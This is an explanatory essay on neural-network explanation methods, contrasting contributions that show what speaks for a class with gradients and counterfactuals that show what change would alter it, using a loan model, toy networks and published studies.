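# What speaks for a class and what would change it: two questions about a classifier's decision

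## What are the two questions, and how can their answers differ?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a photograph "car" or "boat", or a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers today are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer below and passes on a result. Training sets the millions of weights from examples, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network classified a particular photograph as a car. To address this, researchers have developed explanation methods, which take a trained classifier and a single input and give some account of the output. According to Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), dozens of such methods have appeared in the past decade.

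The request "explain why this is a car" can be read as two questions. The evidence question is what in the photograph is evidence for "car". The change question is what change to the photograph would make it more of a car, less of a car, or no car at all. Both questions are reasonable, but their answers can differ, sometimes so much that the most important part of the input for one question is irrelevant to the other. Explanation methods are often presented without a statement of which question they answer.

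### Scores, slopes and heatmaps

A classifier receives an input as a list of numbers, called features. The features are pixels for an image, words for a text, and entries such as income and debt for a loan application. The classifier computes a score, f(x), from the whole list, x. In an image classifier, a high score for "car" means the network is fairly certain a car is present.

Turning the score into a decision requires a rule, usually a threshold, where the applicant is approved if the score reaches a certain value and refused otherwise. With many classes, the rule picks the class with the highest score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, stress that decisions can diverge from scores. A lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high estimated risk of default if the interest rate is high enough, so the same score can lead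 to approval at one bank and refusal at another.

The slope for a feature is the change in the score divided by the change in that feature, when the feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. Researchers often drop the sign and use the size of the slope, or its square, to measure sensitivity, which is how strongly the score reacts to that feature, whether the score rises or falls.

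For images, an explanation method typically yields one number per pixel, and software displays these numbers as colours in a heatmap, a picture with the same shape as the original. Heatmaps of sensitivities and heatmaps of contributions (the signed shares of the score that a method assigns to the pixels) both look like coloured patches over a photograph. Viewers cannot tell from the colours alone which of the two they are looking at, and this is a large part of why the two questions get mixed up.

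### Cars, scooters and a rooster

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) drew this distinction early, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, when they objected to explaining image classifications with slopes. They wrote that slopes show what change would make the image belong more, or less, to the category "car", but do not, strictly speaking, explain the decision, "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image". In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) stated the distinction as two questions, "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?", and called the second more basic.

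Two images show how the answers can differ. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a scooter on a street, in which the empty stretches of road had high sensitivity. Bare road is hardly evidence of a scooter, but it is a good answer to the change question, since painting something motorbike-like onto the road would raise the "scooter" score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) uses a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The classification rests on the rooster's red comb and wattle. A sensitivity heatmap would instead highlight the flowers, which are not evidence of a rooster, because replacing them with the hidden parts of the bird would probably raise the score.

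Samek and Müller co-wrote all four papers and helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that computes contributions. They therefore had a method to recommend when they used the word "basic", and they had found in a 2015 experiment that their heatmaps beat those made from slopes. But the distinction does not depend on them, since it also holds in a model small enough to check with pencil and paper.

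### One loan, two answers

Take an invented lender whose model uses four features: income, debt, years in the current job and number of missed payments. Income and debt are in some fixed unit, say tens of thousands of dollars. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a constant of 2:

f(x) = 1 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × years − 4 × missed payments − 2

The lender approves when the score is 0 or more. An applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 1, five years in her job and no missed payments. Her score is 4 − 3 + 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 1.5, so she gets the loan.

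Both answers are easy to write down for a model of this kind, and Samek and colleagues did so in general form in their 2016 paper. A feature's contribution is the term it adds to the sum, which is its value times its weight. Its sensitivity is the size of the weight alone, or the weight squared. With the other features held fixed, the change in one feature that would bring the applicant's score down to the threshold is her margin of 1.5 divided by the size of that feature's weight.

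| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution | Sensitivity | Single change that brings the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | 4 | +4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Debt | −3 | 1 | −3 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Years in job | +0.5 | 5 | +2.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Missed payments | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +0.375 |

The four contributions add up to 3.5, and the constant lowers that to the score of 1.5. Income is the main thing that speaks for approval, and the five years in the job add some support. Debt speaks against approval, and missed payments contribute nothing.

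The second question is what would overturn the approval. Missed payments contribute nothing to her current score, yet they need the smallest change to reach the threshold, 0.375. Since payments come in whole numbers, a single missed one would drop the score to −2.5, far past the threshold. Income, the strongest point in her favour, could fall by more than a third before the score reached the threshold.

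Both columns are correct. A feature's contribution depends on how strongly the model's output responds to the feature and how much of the feature is present. Sensitivity depends only on the strength of the response. The model's output is very sensitive to missed payments, but they contribute nothing here because this applicant has none.

A contribution is therefore a poor guide to what a change would do. Income contributes +4, but one more unit of income adds only 1 to the score. Sarpong and Commey distinguish splitting up a prediction from asking how it would change if someone intervened on a feature, and they regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. A feature's contribution and the effect of raising it can even have opposite signs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a minimal example, f = x₁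 − x₂ at the point where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The score is 2, and each feature contributes +1. The slopes are +1 and −1, so raising the second feature would lower the score even though that feature contributes positively to it.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Their model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, which has the larger slope. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, which reverses the ranking. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, which must be a slip, since its own total is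 115,000.) Ancona and colleagues conclude that these are two different tasks. They add that the tasks converge when the model is linear, that is, a weighted sum like the ones here. This seems inconsistent with their own example, which is linear and gives opposite rankings.

The loan model suggests that one list of numbers cannot serve both purposes. Its slopes are the same for every applicant, but the scores differ. A list determined by the slopes alone would also be the same for every applicant, so it could not add up to each applicant's score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a more general result of this type for models made of many linear pieces.

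The literature uses "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions, because they describe a tiny neighbourhood of the input, and call contributions "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the weights of a linear model, which are its slopes, the "global" attribution and the weights times the inputs the "local" one. Both usages are sensible, so a reader has to check the formula to see which is meant.

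The sensitivities in the table depend on the unit of measurement. If the lender records debt in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the size of the weight shrinks from 3 to 0.3 and the value grows from 1 to 10. The contribution is still −3, but the sensitivity falls from second place to last, although nothing about the applicant or the lender's behaviour has changed. Saying that missed payments would overturn the approval "soonest" therefore assumes some way of comparing a missed payment with a dollar of debt or a year in a job. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) divides each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data, which is sensible but still a convention.

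The other choice is to measure every feature from zero. The clean payment record, with no missed payments, then contributes nothing, because zero times anything is zero. A loan officer would surely say that the clean record counts in her favour, and it would if the calculation measured from an average applicant, who has missed a payment now and then. In images, too, the absence of something can be evidence. Samek and colleagues show a handwritten "3" for which the strong evidence includes the absence of a stroke on the left that an "8" would have.

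### Checking a model, contesting a refusal

People who check models want to know what a decision was based on, because a model can be right for bad reasons or make mistakes that don't show up in its accuracy. Samek and colleagues' 2017 overview describes a system trained to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma patients with heart problems were at much lower risk than healthy people. This was true in the data, but only because doctors had kept most of these patients under strict supervision. Using the predictions to decide who needs care would have put them in danger. A doctor who saw that asthma counted towards "low risk" would have spotted the mistake at once.

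This is largely a job for the evidence question, but contributions alone can mislead a checker. Suppose an auditor reviews the invented lender's approvals, and most of the approved applicants have no missed payments. Missed payments then contribute zero in most files, and the auditor might conclude that the model ignores them, even though they carry the heaviest weight in the model. Sensitivities would show that weight immediately, but they would not show that this particular applicant got her loan mostly because of her income. I think the auditor should ask both questions and keep the answers separate.

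Someone refused a loan usually has a more practical question. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who wants to know whether earning more would be enough. If the applicant from the table had one missed payment, her score would be −2.5, a refusal. The missed payment would be the largest contribution against her, at −4. This accurately describes what counted against her, but she can't act on it because the payment is in the past. Mc Grath and colleagues note that recent delinquencies are fixed, so recommending a change to them is of little use. To change the decision, she could pay off about 0.83 units of debt, raise her income by 2.5, or combine smaller amounts of both. For the applicant who was approved, the same calculation gives what Mc Grath and colleagues call a safety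 margin, which answers "How much was I accepted by?"

The two answers can differ widely on real data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. They applied SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature a weight for its average effect on the output. The loan amount received the largest weight in all four refused applications they examined. An applicant cannot tell from this whether asking for a smaller loan would be enough to get approved. So the researchers also searched for the smallest sets of features that would reverse the refusal if replaced with average values. One application had six such sets and another had fifteen. The only set they shared was the loan amount alone, even though SHAP had ranked the same features at the top for both.

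In a further test, they let only the loan amount and the income vary for the second of these applicants. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one would have won approval. Then they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, so that the applicant had to change both. The weights were still 0.5 each, so she could not have told from them alone which lender had turned her down.

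## What does a gradient tell us about a classification?

In the loan model, the gradient was the list of weights, which was the same for every applicant. In a deep network, the slopes of the score change with the input, so each photograph has its own gradient, which software has to compute. This takes little computation because backpropagation, a procedure developers already use for training, works backwards through the layers and gives the slopes for all the pixels in one pass.

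### Explanation vectors and saliency maps

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a decision by the slopes of a class probability, which they called the explanation vector. They defined it in two ways. For any number of classes, it is the gradient of the probability that the input does not belong to the class the classifier gave it, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the assigned class less likely. For two classes, they use the gradient of the probability of the positive class, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes that class more likely. If the invented lender turned scores into probabilities of approval, the approved applicant's income would get a negative entry under the first definition and a positive one under the second.

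Some classifiers output only a label, which has no gradient. For such a classifier, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth approximation to its labels and take the gradient of the approximation.

In one example from Baehrens and colleagues, a classifier separates handwritten twos from eights. The explanation vector of a two marks the strokes that an eight would have but this two lacks. The researchers also drew artificial digits by taking equal steps along the vector. Some twos turned into eights, but some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. The researchers conclude that the vectors show how to edit a digit to change its label, which answers the question of what would change the decision. They also treat the missing strokes as evidence for the original label, saying that the digit counted as a two because it lacked them.

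Their largest example comes from drug discovery, where chemists need to know how to modify a promising compound and so naturally ask what would change its classification. The model predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. When the researchers ranked the substructures by average slope over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten known to cause mutations came near the top. The five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. Epoxides usually make a molecule mutagenic, but their slopes were just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. Chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect.

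In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied slopes to large image classifiers. Their saliency map gives each pixel the size of the slope of the class score, without its sign. For a colour pixel, which consists of three numbers, the map keeps the largest of the three sizes. They describe the highlighted pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error rate with five guesses per image was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winning system, unlike theirs, had learned from more than image labels. The slopes therefore carry information about where the object is, although they can also highlight other places, such as the empty road in the scooter example.

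Simonyan and colleagues justify the map by pointing to a weighted sum, in which they treat the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. By that measure, missed payments would be the most important feature in the loan table, even though missed payments contributed nothing there.

### What squared slopes add up to

Many papers square the slopes instead of taking their size. As Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, point out, the squares add up to the squared length of the gradient and not to the score:

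(slope 1)² + (slope 2)² + … = (length of the gradient)²

In the loan model the squared weights are 1, 9, 0.25 and 16, which makes 26.25 for every applicant, whatever the score.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) shows that the squared slopes divide up a small drop in the score. Suppose every feature moves by 0.01 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the score. The approved applicant's score of 1.5 then falls by 0.01 × 26.25 = 0.2625, of which 0.16 comes from missed payments, 0.09 from debt, 0.01 from income and 0.0025 from years in the job. The other 1.2375 of the score remains unexplained. A smaller step would leave even more unexplained, so only the proportions between the squares are meaningful.

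Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, describe this as explaining the variation of a function rather than its value. They study anomaly detectors, where the score can be a distance from normal examples. Such a distance grows at the same rate however far out the input is. The squared slopes therefore add up to 1 for a mild oddity and for an extreme one. (Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote this criticism and the two before it, and he was also one of the authors of the 2009 proposal.)

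Taking sizes or squares also discards the direction of the effect. A heatmap of the loan model would show income and debt alike, although one raises the score and the other lowers it. Arras and colleagues found the same problem in a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. In a post about space, layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the word "ride" counted strongly against topics other than motorcycles, but the squared slopes highlighted it in the same colour as words in favour. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares slopes with contributions for a network that forecasts a small chaotic system, and reports that the sign distinguishes these types of explanation most sharply.

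*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) argues that the sign of a gradient can depend on the size of the perturbation used in the calculation, so adding up maps with different settings can make real effects cancel. Squaring the gradients first avoids this. This dependence on perturbation size is one more reason not to read the sign as evidence for or against the class. But the sign does show which way a small change would move the score, and squaring discards that information.

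### Three change questions

So far "the change question" has covered three questions: how fast the score moves at this exact input, how far it would move after a larger change to the input, and what the smallest change is that would alter the class.

In a weighted sum like the loan model, the slopes and the score determine all three. The loan table gave the smallest change for each feature alone. If all the features may change together, the length of the smallest step is the score divided by the length of the gradient. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this result for linear classifiers in general. For the approved applicant, this length is 1.5 / √26.25, or about 0.29.

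Once the score bends, the three answers can separate. Take a model with two features:

f = x₁ − 10 × max(0, x₂ − 1)

The class is positive when f is above 0. The second feature might be the share of a credit limit that a customer is using, with no penalty up to the limit and a steep penalty above it. A customer with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.9 has no penalty, so the score is 2.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
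| Slope at this input | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of a larger change on the score | Lowering it by 0.5: −0.5 | Raising it by 0.5: −4 |
| Change that brings the score to 0 | −2 | +0.3 |

The slope for x₂ is zero because a slightly higher or lower value leaves the customer under the limit. But raising x₂ by 0.3, to 1.2, produces a penalty of 10 × 0.2 = 2 and brings the score to the boundary. To reach the boundary through x₁ alone, x₁ would have to fall by 2. A saliency map would highlight only x₁, although a much smaller change in x₂ is enough to lose the positive class. Changing both features together shortens the distance only slightly, since the shortest route lowers x₁ by 0.03 and raises x₂ by 0.297.

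This example counts against the simple view that gradients answer the change question and decompositions answer the evidence question. The gradient is right about tiny changes but misleading about the other two matters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the same warning, using the example of a unit that is switched off. The slopes at the input are all zero, but a feature can still matter once a change switches the unit on.

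Baehrens and colleagues illustrated this difficulty in 2009 with three clusters of points in a row, the middle one in a class of its own. At the centre of the middle cluster the class probability is at its peak, so every slope is zero, although moving far enough left or right changes the class. They suggested looking at the curvature, meaning how the slopes change, which shows that the horizontal position matters in both directions. Curvature does not help with the credit customer, because the function is flat in x₂ around 0.9 and the curvature is therefore zero as well. For flat regions they proposed smoothing the classifier more widely or measuring the distance to the class boundary.

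Measuring that distance requires searching beyond the input. Montavon and colleagues treat this search as a minimisation problem, which involves evaluating the model many times and may have no reliable solution when the function is irregular. Methods that produce counterfactual explanations (nearby inputs in another class) search in this way.

### When the score has levelled off

The customer's x₂ had a zero slope because it had not yet begun to affect the score. A slope can also be zero because a feature has already done all it can, which researchers call saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a model with one feature:

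f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score is 0 at x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and then stays there. At x = 2, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. Since x is the only feature and the score would have been 0 without it, x produced the whole score, but its contribution as measured by the gradient is 0.

The zero is correct for tiny changes, since 1.9 and 2.1 give the same score as 2. It is a poor guide to larger changes, because lowering x to 0.5 halves the score. It also does not show at all what speaks for the class. An image classifier could behave like this if a photograph showed far more of a car than the network needed. Removing a little of the car would then not change the score, and the slopes for the car's pixels could be close to zero.

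Sundararajan and colleagues say that gradients violate "sensitivity" here, by which they mean a rule rather than the size of a slope. The rule is that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive some credit. They designed integrated gradients, which averages the slopes between a reference input and the actual one, to satisfy it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* instead credits the score of 1 to the constant 1 at the start of the formula and gives nothing to x. It objects that with a reference input, the answer depends on which reference one picks. The choice does matter in this example, because x gets credit for the whole score when 2 is compared with 0, but for none of it when 2 is compared with 1.5.

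### Tiny changes to every pixel

Slopes can also look too small and disordered to matter when together they are enough to change the class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with the arithmetic of a weighted sum. If every feature shifts by a small amount ε, each in whichever direction moves the score the desired way, the total effect is

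change in score = ε × average size of a slope × number of features

When every feature shifts by the same ε, the effect on the score grows with the number of features. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the slopes have an average size of 0.01. Moving one number across its whole range changes the score by only about 0.01. A shift of 0.004 is about one step on the 256-level scale that image files commonly use, and nobody would see the difference if every number shifted by that much. But if each shift is in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.00004 per number on average and by 6 in total, which could easily be enough to change the class.

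The directions of the shifts matter a great deal. If the same shifts went up or down at random, most would cancel, and the typical net effect would be about 0.015 for slopes of similar size. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely changes a classification, while a pattern that follows the sign of every slope can.

A gradient heatmap can look like noise and still be accurate. No pixel stands out, and neighbouring pixels may have slopes of opposite sign, so people see no shape in it. But small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues found this even in a single-layer classifier that tells threes from sevens. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 according to the signs of the weights raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the pattern of signs did not look related to threes or sevens. That shift is visible, but people can still read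 the digits. For GoogLeNet, a deep network, shifting each value in a photograph by 0.007 was enough to change the class.

The formula is exact only for a weighted sum. In a deep network, the slopes might change before the shift is complete, as they do for the credit customer. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common networks behave almost linearly because networks that do are easier to train, and their results support this. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of digits after a single step along the signs of the slopes.

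The smallest change that alters a picture's class can be useless to someone who asks what would make the picture less of a car, because they probably have in mind a change like removing the wheels.

### Slopes in work of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still interpret slopes literally where small changes matter, as in weather forecasting, where small errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors in the forecast. Higgs and colleagues examined a network's slopes on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists have long used as a model of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the correct slopes and compare them with those of a network trained to imitate the system. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but its slopes could be furthest from the correct ones where it forecast best. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model reacts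 to changes as the real system does.

Other methods use the gradient as one step. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) computes a sensitivity map from the gradient, then multiplies it by the input to get a separate contribution map.

Gradients can also estimate the effect of larger changes inside a language model with less computation than measuring them directly. To find which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two matched prompts, for instance with one name swapped for another, then copy one part's activity from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every part. Attribution patching instead estimates the change for every part by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to that part's activity by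 the difference in activity between the two prompts. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass.

The estimate has the same weakness as in the credit example, where the slope predicts no effect from raising x₂ by 0.5 but the true effect is −4. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both warn that a part can matter even when its slope is close to zero, and describe a variant that averages slopes along the path between the two prompts.

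Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in how the rest of the network responds to the change. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched part made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. They instead calculate the curvature of the whole network in the direction of the change and divide its effect by the original estimate. If the ratio is near 1, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Researchers can therefore use slopes to estimate the effect of every part and correct only the doubtful estimates. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a version that takes five short steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The theory assumes a smooth function, though. At the credit customer's starting point, a curvature correction would still be zero, and only the later steps past the limit would reflect the penalty.

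*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the procedure but replaced the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the correlation with the effects of actual patching was 0.006 for the slope-based estimates and 0.956 for the replacement. This is one of the paper's most striking comparisons, but in it, rules designed to measure what speaks for a class predicted the effect of a large change far better than the slopes did.

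## How do decomposition methods measure what speaks for a class?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the source of the coefficients in the last comparison, extends contributions beyond weighted sums, where each feature has its own term. A deep network has no such term for a pixel, because the pixel's value passes through many layers of units before it affects the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, addressed this by treating each unit as a small weighted sum. LRP starts from the score and divides it among the units one layer down. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and repeats this until the whole score has been divided among the pixels.

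### The conservation rule

LRP's defining requirement is that every layer holds the same total credit:

f(x) = total credit in the layer below the score = … = total of the features' contributions

A positive contribution counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that contributions can add up to the score and still explain it badly, and they give a formula that does this. In the loan model, the formula divides the approved applicant's score of 1.5 in proportion to the size of each feature's term, ignoring the signs. Income gets about 0.63, debt 0.47 and years in the job 0.39. These add up to the score apart from rounding, but debt now counts as evidence for approval even though its term is negative.

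Bach and colleagues find it more plausible to keep each term with its sign and add an equal share of the constant, here −0.5. Income then gets 3.5, debt −3.5, years in the job 2 and missed payments −0.5. This is better, although the applicant's clean payment record now counts slightly against her, only because it received a share of the constant. Montavon and colleagues mention two absurd methods that also conserve the score, one that spreads it evenly over all the pixels and one that gives all of it to the first pixel.

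### Dividing a unit's credit

LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing each unit's credit. A network with two features and two units in between is enough to compare the main ones:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

f = 2h₁ + h₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 3 and the score is 5. Each unit outputs its sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Such units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, and many image classifiers consist largely of them.

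The basic rule divides a unit's credit in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum:

credit from unit j to input i = (value of i × weight from i to j) / (sum at j) × credit of j

h₁ supplied 2 of the score of 5 and h₂ supplied 3, so these are their credits. The sum at h₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, so h₁ passes 2/1 × 2 = 4 to x₁ and −1/1 × 2 = −2 to x₂. The sum at h₂ is 2 + 1 = 3, so h₂ passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. In total, x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −1.

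If a unit's sum includes a constant, some of the credit goes to the constant, and the sum of the features' contributions differs from the score by that amount, as it did in the loan table.

The basic rule can give unreliable results when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The epsilon rule moves the divisor away from zero by adding a small number, ε, to a positive sum or subtracting it from a negative one, but some credit is lost at every unit. With ε = 1, which is large for such a small network, the contributions are 2.92 and −0.21, and almost half the score is lost.

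Bach and colleagues also propose a rule that treats positive and negative terms separately. In the notation of most later papers, it is

credit from j to i = (α × i's share of the positive terms − β × i's share of the negative terms) × credit of j

where α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so readers who compare papers have to watch the sign of β.) With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ passes 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, which happens to match the basic rule. But h₂ has no negative terms, so the formula would make it pass on twice the credit it received unless the software makes an exception.

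Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative terms. Then h₁ passes its whole credit of 2 to x₁, and h₂ still passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

| Rule | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | +2.92 | −0.21 | 2.71 |
| Positive-only | +4 | +1 | 5 |

The basic and positive-only rules both conserve the score, but x₂ counts against the class under the basic rule and for it under the positive-only rule. This is because x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂ in this network, and both units increase the class score. The basic rule offsets one effect against the other, while the positive-only rule counts only x₂'s positive contribution to h₂.

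Changing the inputs doesn't settle which rule is right. Setting x₂ to 0 would raise the score from 5 to 6, which fits the basic rule's −1. Setting x₁ to 0 would lower the score from 5 to 1, which fits the positive-only rule's +4 and not the basic rule's +6. Bach and colleagues suggest a further constraint, that an input with a larger positive term should get at least as much credit as one with a smaller one, but both rules satisfy it. The conservation rule doesn't determine whether holding back a favourable unit counts as evidence against the class, so anyone who asks what speaks for the class has to decide that.

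### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on LRP, considered the choice among its rules mainly heuristic and tried to derive the rules from a principle. They started from Taylor approximation, which estimates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes at that point. If the chosen point is a root, meaning an input where the score is zero, then

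contribution of a feature = slope at the root × (feature's value − its value at the root)

For a photograph of a building, a good root would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. Searching for such a root for a whole network is as unreliable as searching for the nearest class boundary. Bach and colleagues had warned that the search can end at an image that looks identical to the photograph, which makes the differences between the two uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by using a simple formula to find a separate root for each unit.

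In the small network, the method keeps x₂ at 1 for h₁ and lowers x₁ until the unit's output reaches zero at (1, 1). The credit of h₁ is 2h₁, which has a slope of 2 in x₁, and x₁ has moved by 1, so its contribution is 2. The contribution of x₂ is zero because it hasn't moved. The root for h₂ is (0, 0), which gives contributions of 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The totals are 4 and 1, the same as under the positive-only rule, which Montavon and colleagues derive for inputs that cannot be negative. x₂ gets no negative contribution for lowering h₁ because the comparison at h₁ never changes x₂.

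When the inputs can take any value, the method uses the nearest root instead. For h₁ this is (1.5, 1.5), and both features get 1, since x₂ now gets credit for being below its value at the root, where the unit switches off. The resulting rule divides credit in proportion to the squared weights, and both features end up with 2.5, which is a third way to split the total of 5. The derivation replaces the choice of rule with a choice of root, which is a reference input chosen at every unit.

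Deep Taylor decomposition never assigns a negative contribution because it assumes that no pixel contradicts the class. Ancona and colleagues dispute this assumption. In their experiments on handwritten digits, removing pixels with negative contributions raised the score, so the images did contain evidence against the class.

Montavon and colleagues tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer to output 100 if one of the two digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. A version of the rule for pixels with fixed minimum and maximum values gave contributions that added up to the output and covered the target digit well, but the squared slopes put a considerable share on the empty border of the image.

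The derivation needs more assumptions for deeper networks. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object that it assumes each unit's credit equals its output, which is true only at the last layer. In the small network, h₁ has an output of 1 but a credit of 2. A fixed multiple like this is harmless, but in a deep network the multiple can change with the input, and a single unit's root does not account for this.

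### Gradient times input

A simpler way to get contributions is to multiply each feature's slope by its value. In the small network, the slope for x₁ is 2 + 1 = 3, because raising x₁ raises both units. The slope for x₂ is −2 + 1 = −1. Multiplying these slopes by the feature values, 2 and 1, gives contributions of 6 and −1, the same as the basic rule gives.

This is no coincidence. Suppose that a unit's credit equals its output times the slope of the score with respect to that output. This is true at the top, where the credit is the score itself and the slope is 1. The basic rule then passes the following amount from unit j to input i:

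(value of i × weight / sum at j) × (output of j × slope for j)

An active ReLU outputs its sum, so the output and the sum cancel, leaving the value of i times the weight times the slope for j. An inactive ReLU outputs zero and passes on nothing. By the chain rule, adding these amounts over all the units that i feeds into gives the value of i times the slope for i. The supposition therefore also holds one layer down, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the features.

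If the network has no constants, the contributions also add up to the score. Raising every feature by 1% raises every active unit and the score by 1%, so the feature values times their slopes must add up to the score. With constants, the two methods still agree if the basic rule includes the constant in the unit's sum, but their contributions may not add up to the score.

Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version. When ε is small enough to ignore, the epsilon rule is always gradient times input with each unit's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its sum. For ReLUs, the ratio and the slope are the same. They also covered DeepLIFT, which splits up the difference between an input's score and a reference input's score. DeepLIFT equals the epsilon rule when the reference is all zeros, the network has no constants and every unit outputs zero for a sum of zero.

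Integrated gradients isn't equivalent in general, but Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates it well. In the small network, with zeros as the reference, all four methods give 6 and −1.

The equivalence with slopes depends on the type of unit. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero. At a sum of 0.01, the ratio of output to sum is about 50, but the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule produced no meaningful contributions for networks with sigmoid units and concentrated the credit on a few pixels.

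In ReLU networks, the basic rule multiplies each feature's value by its slope at the input, so it fails where the slopes do. In Sundararajan and colleagues' model, for example, the output has levelled off at x = 2, so the slope is zero and the rule gives x no credit.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* suggests that this family resemblance is hard to escape. It considers any method that meets three conditions:

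- The contributions add up to the difference between the score and the score of a reference input (completeness).
- A feature that never affects the output gets nothing (sensitivity, in yet another meaning of the word).
- If a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs (linearity).

For a smooth model, the paper proves that every such method gives

contribution = slope × (value − reference value) + remainder

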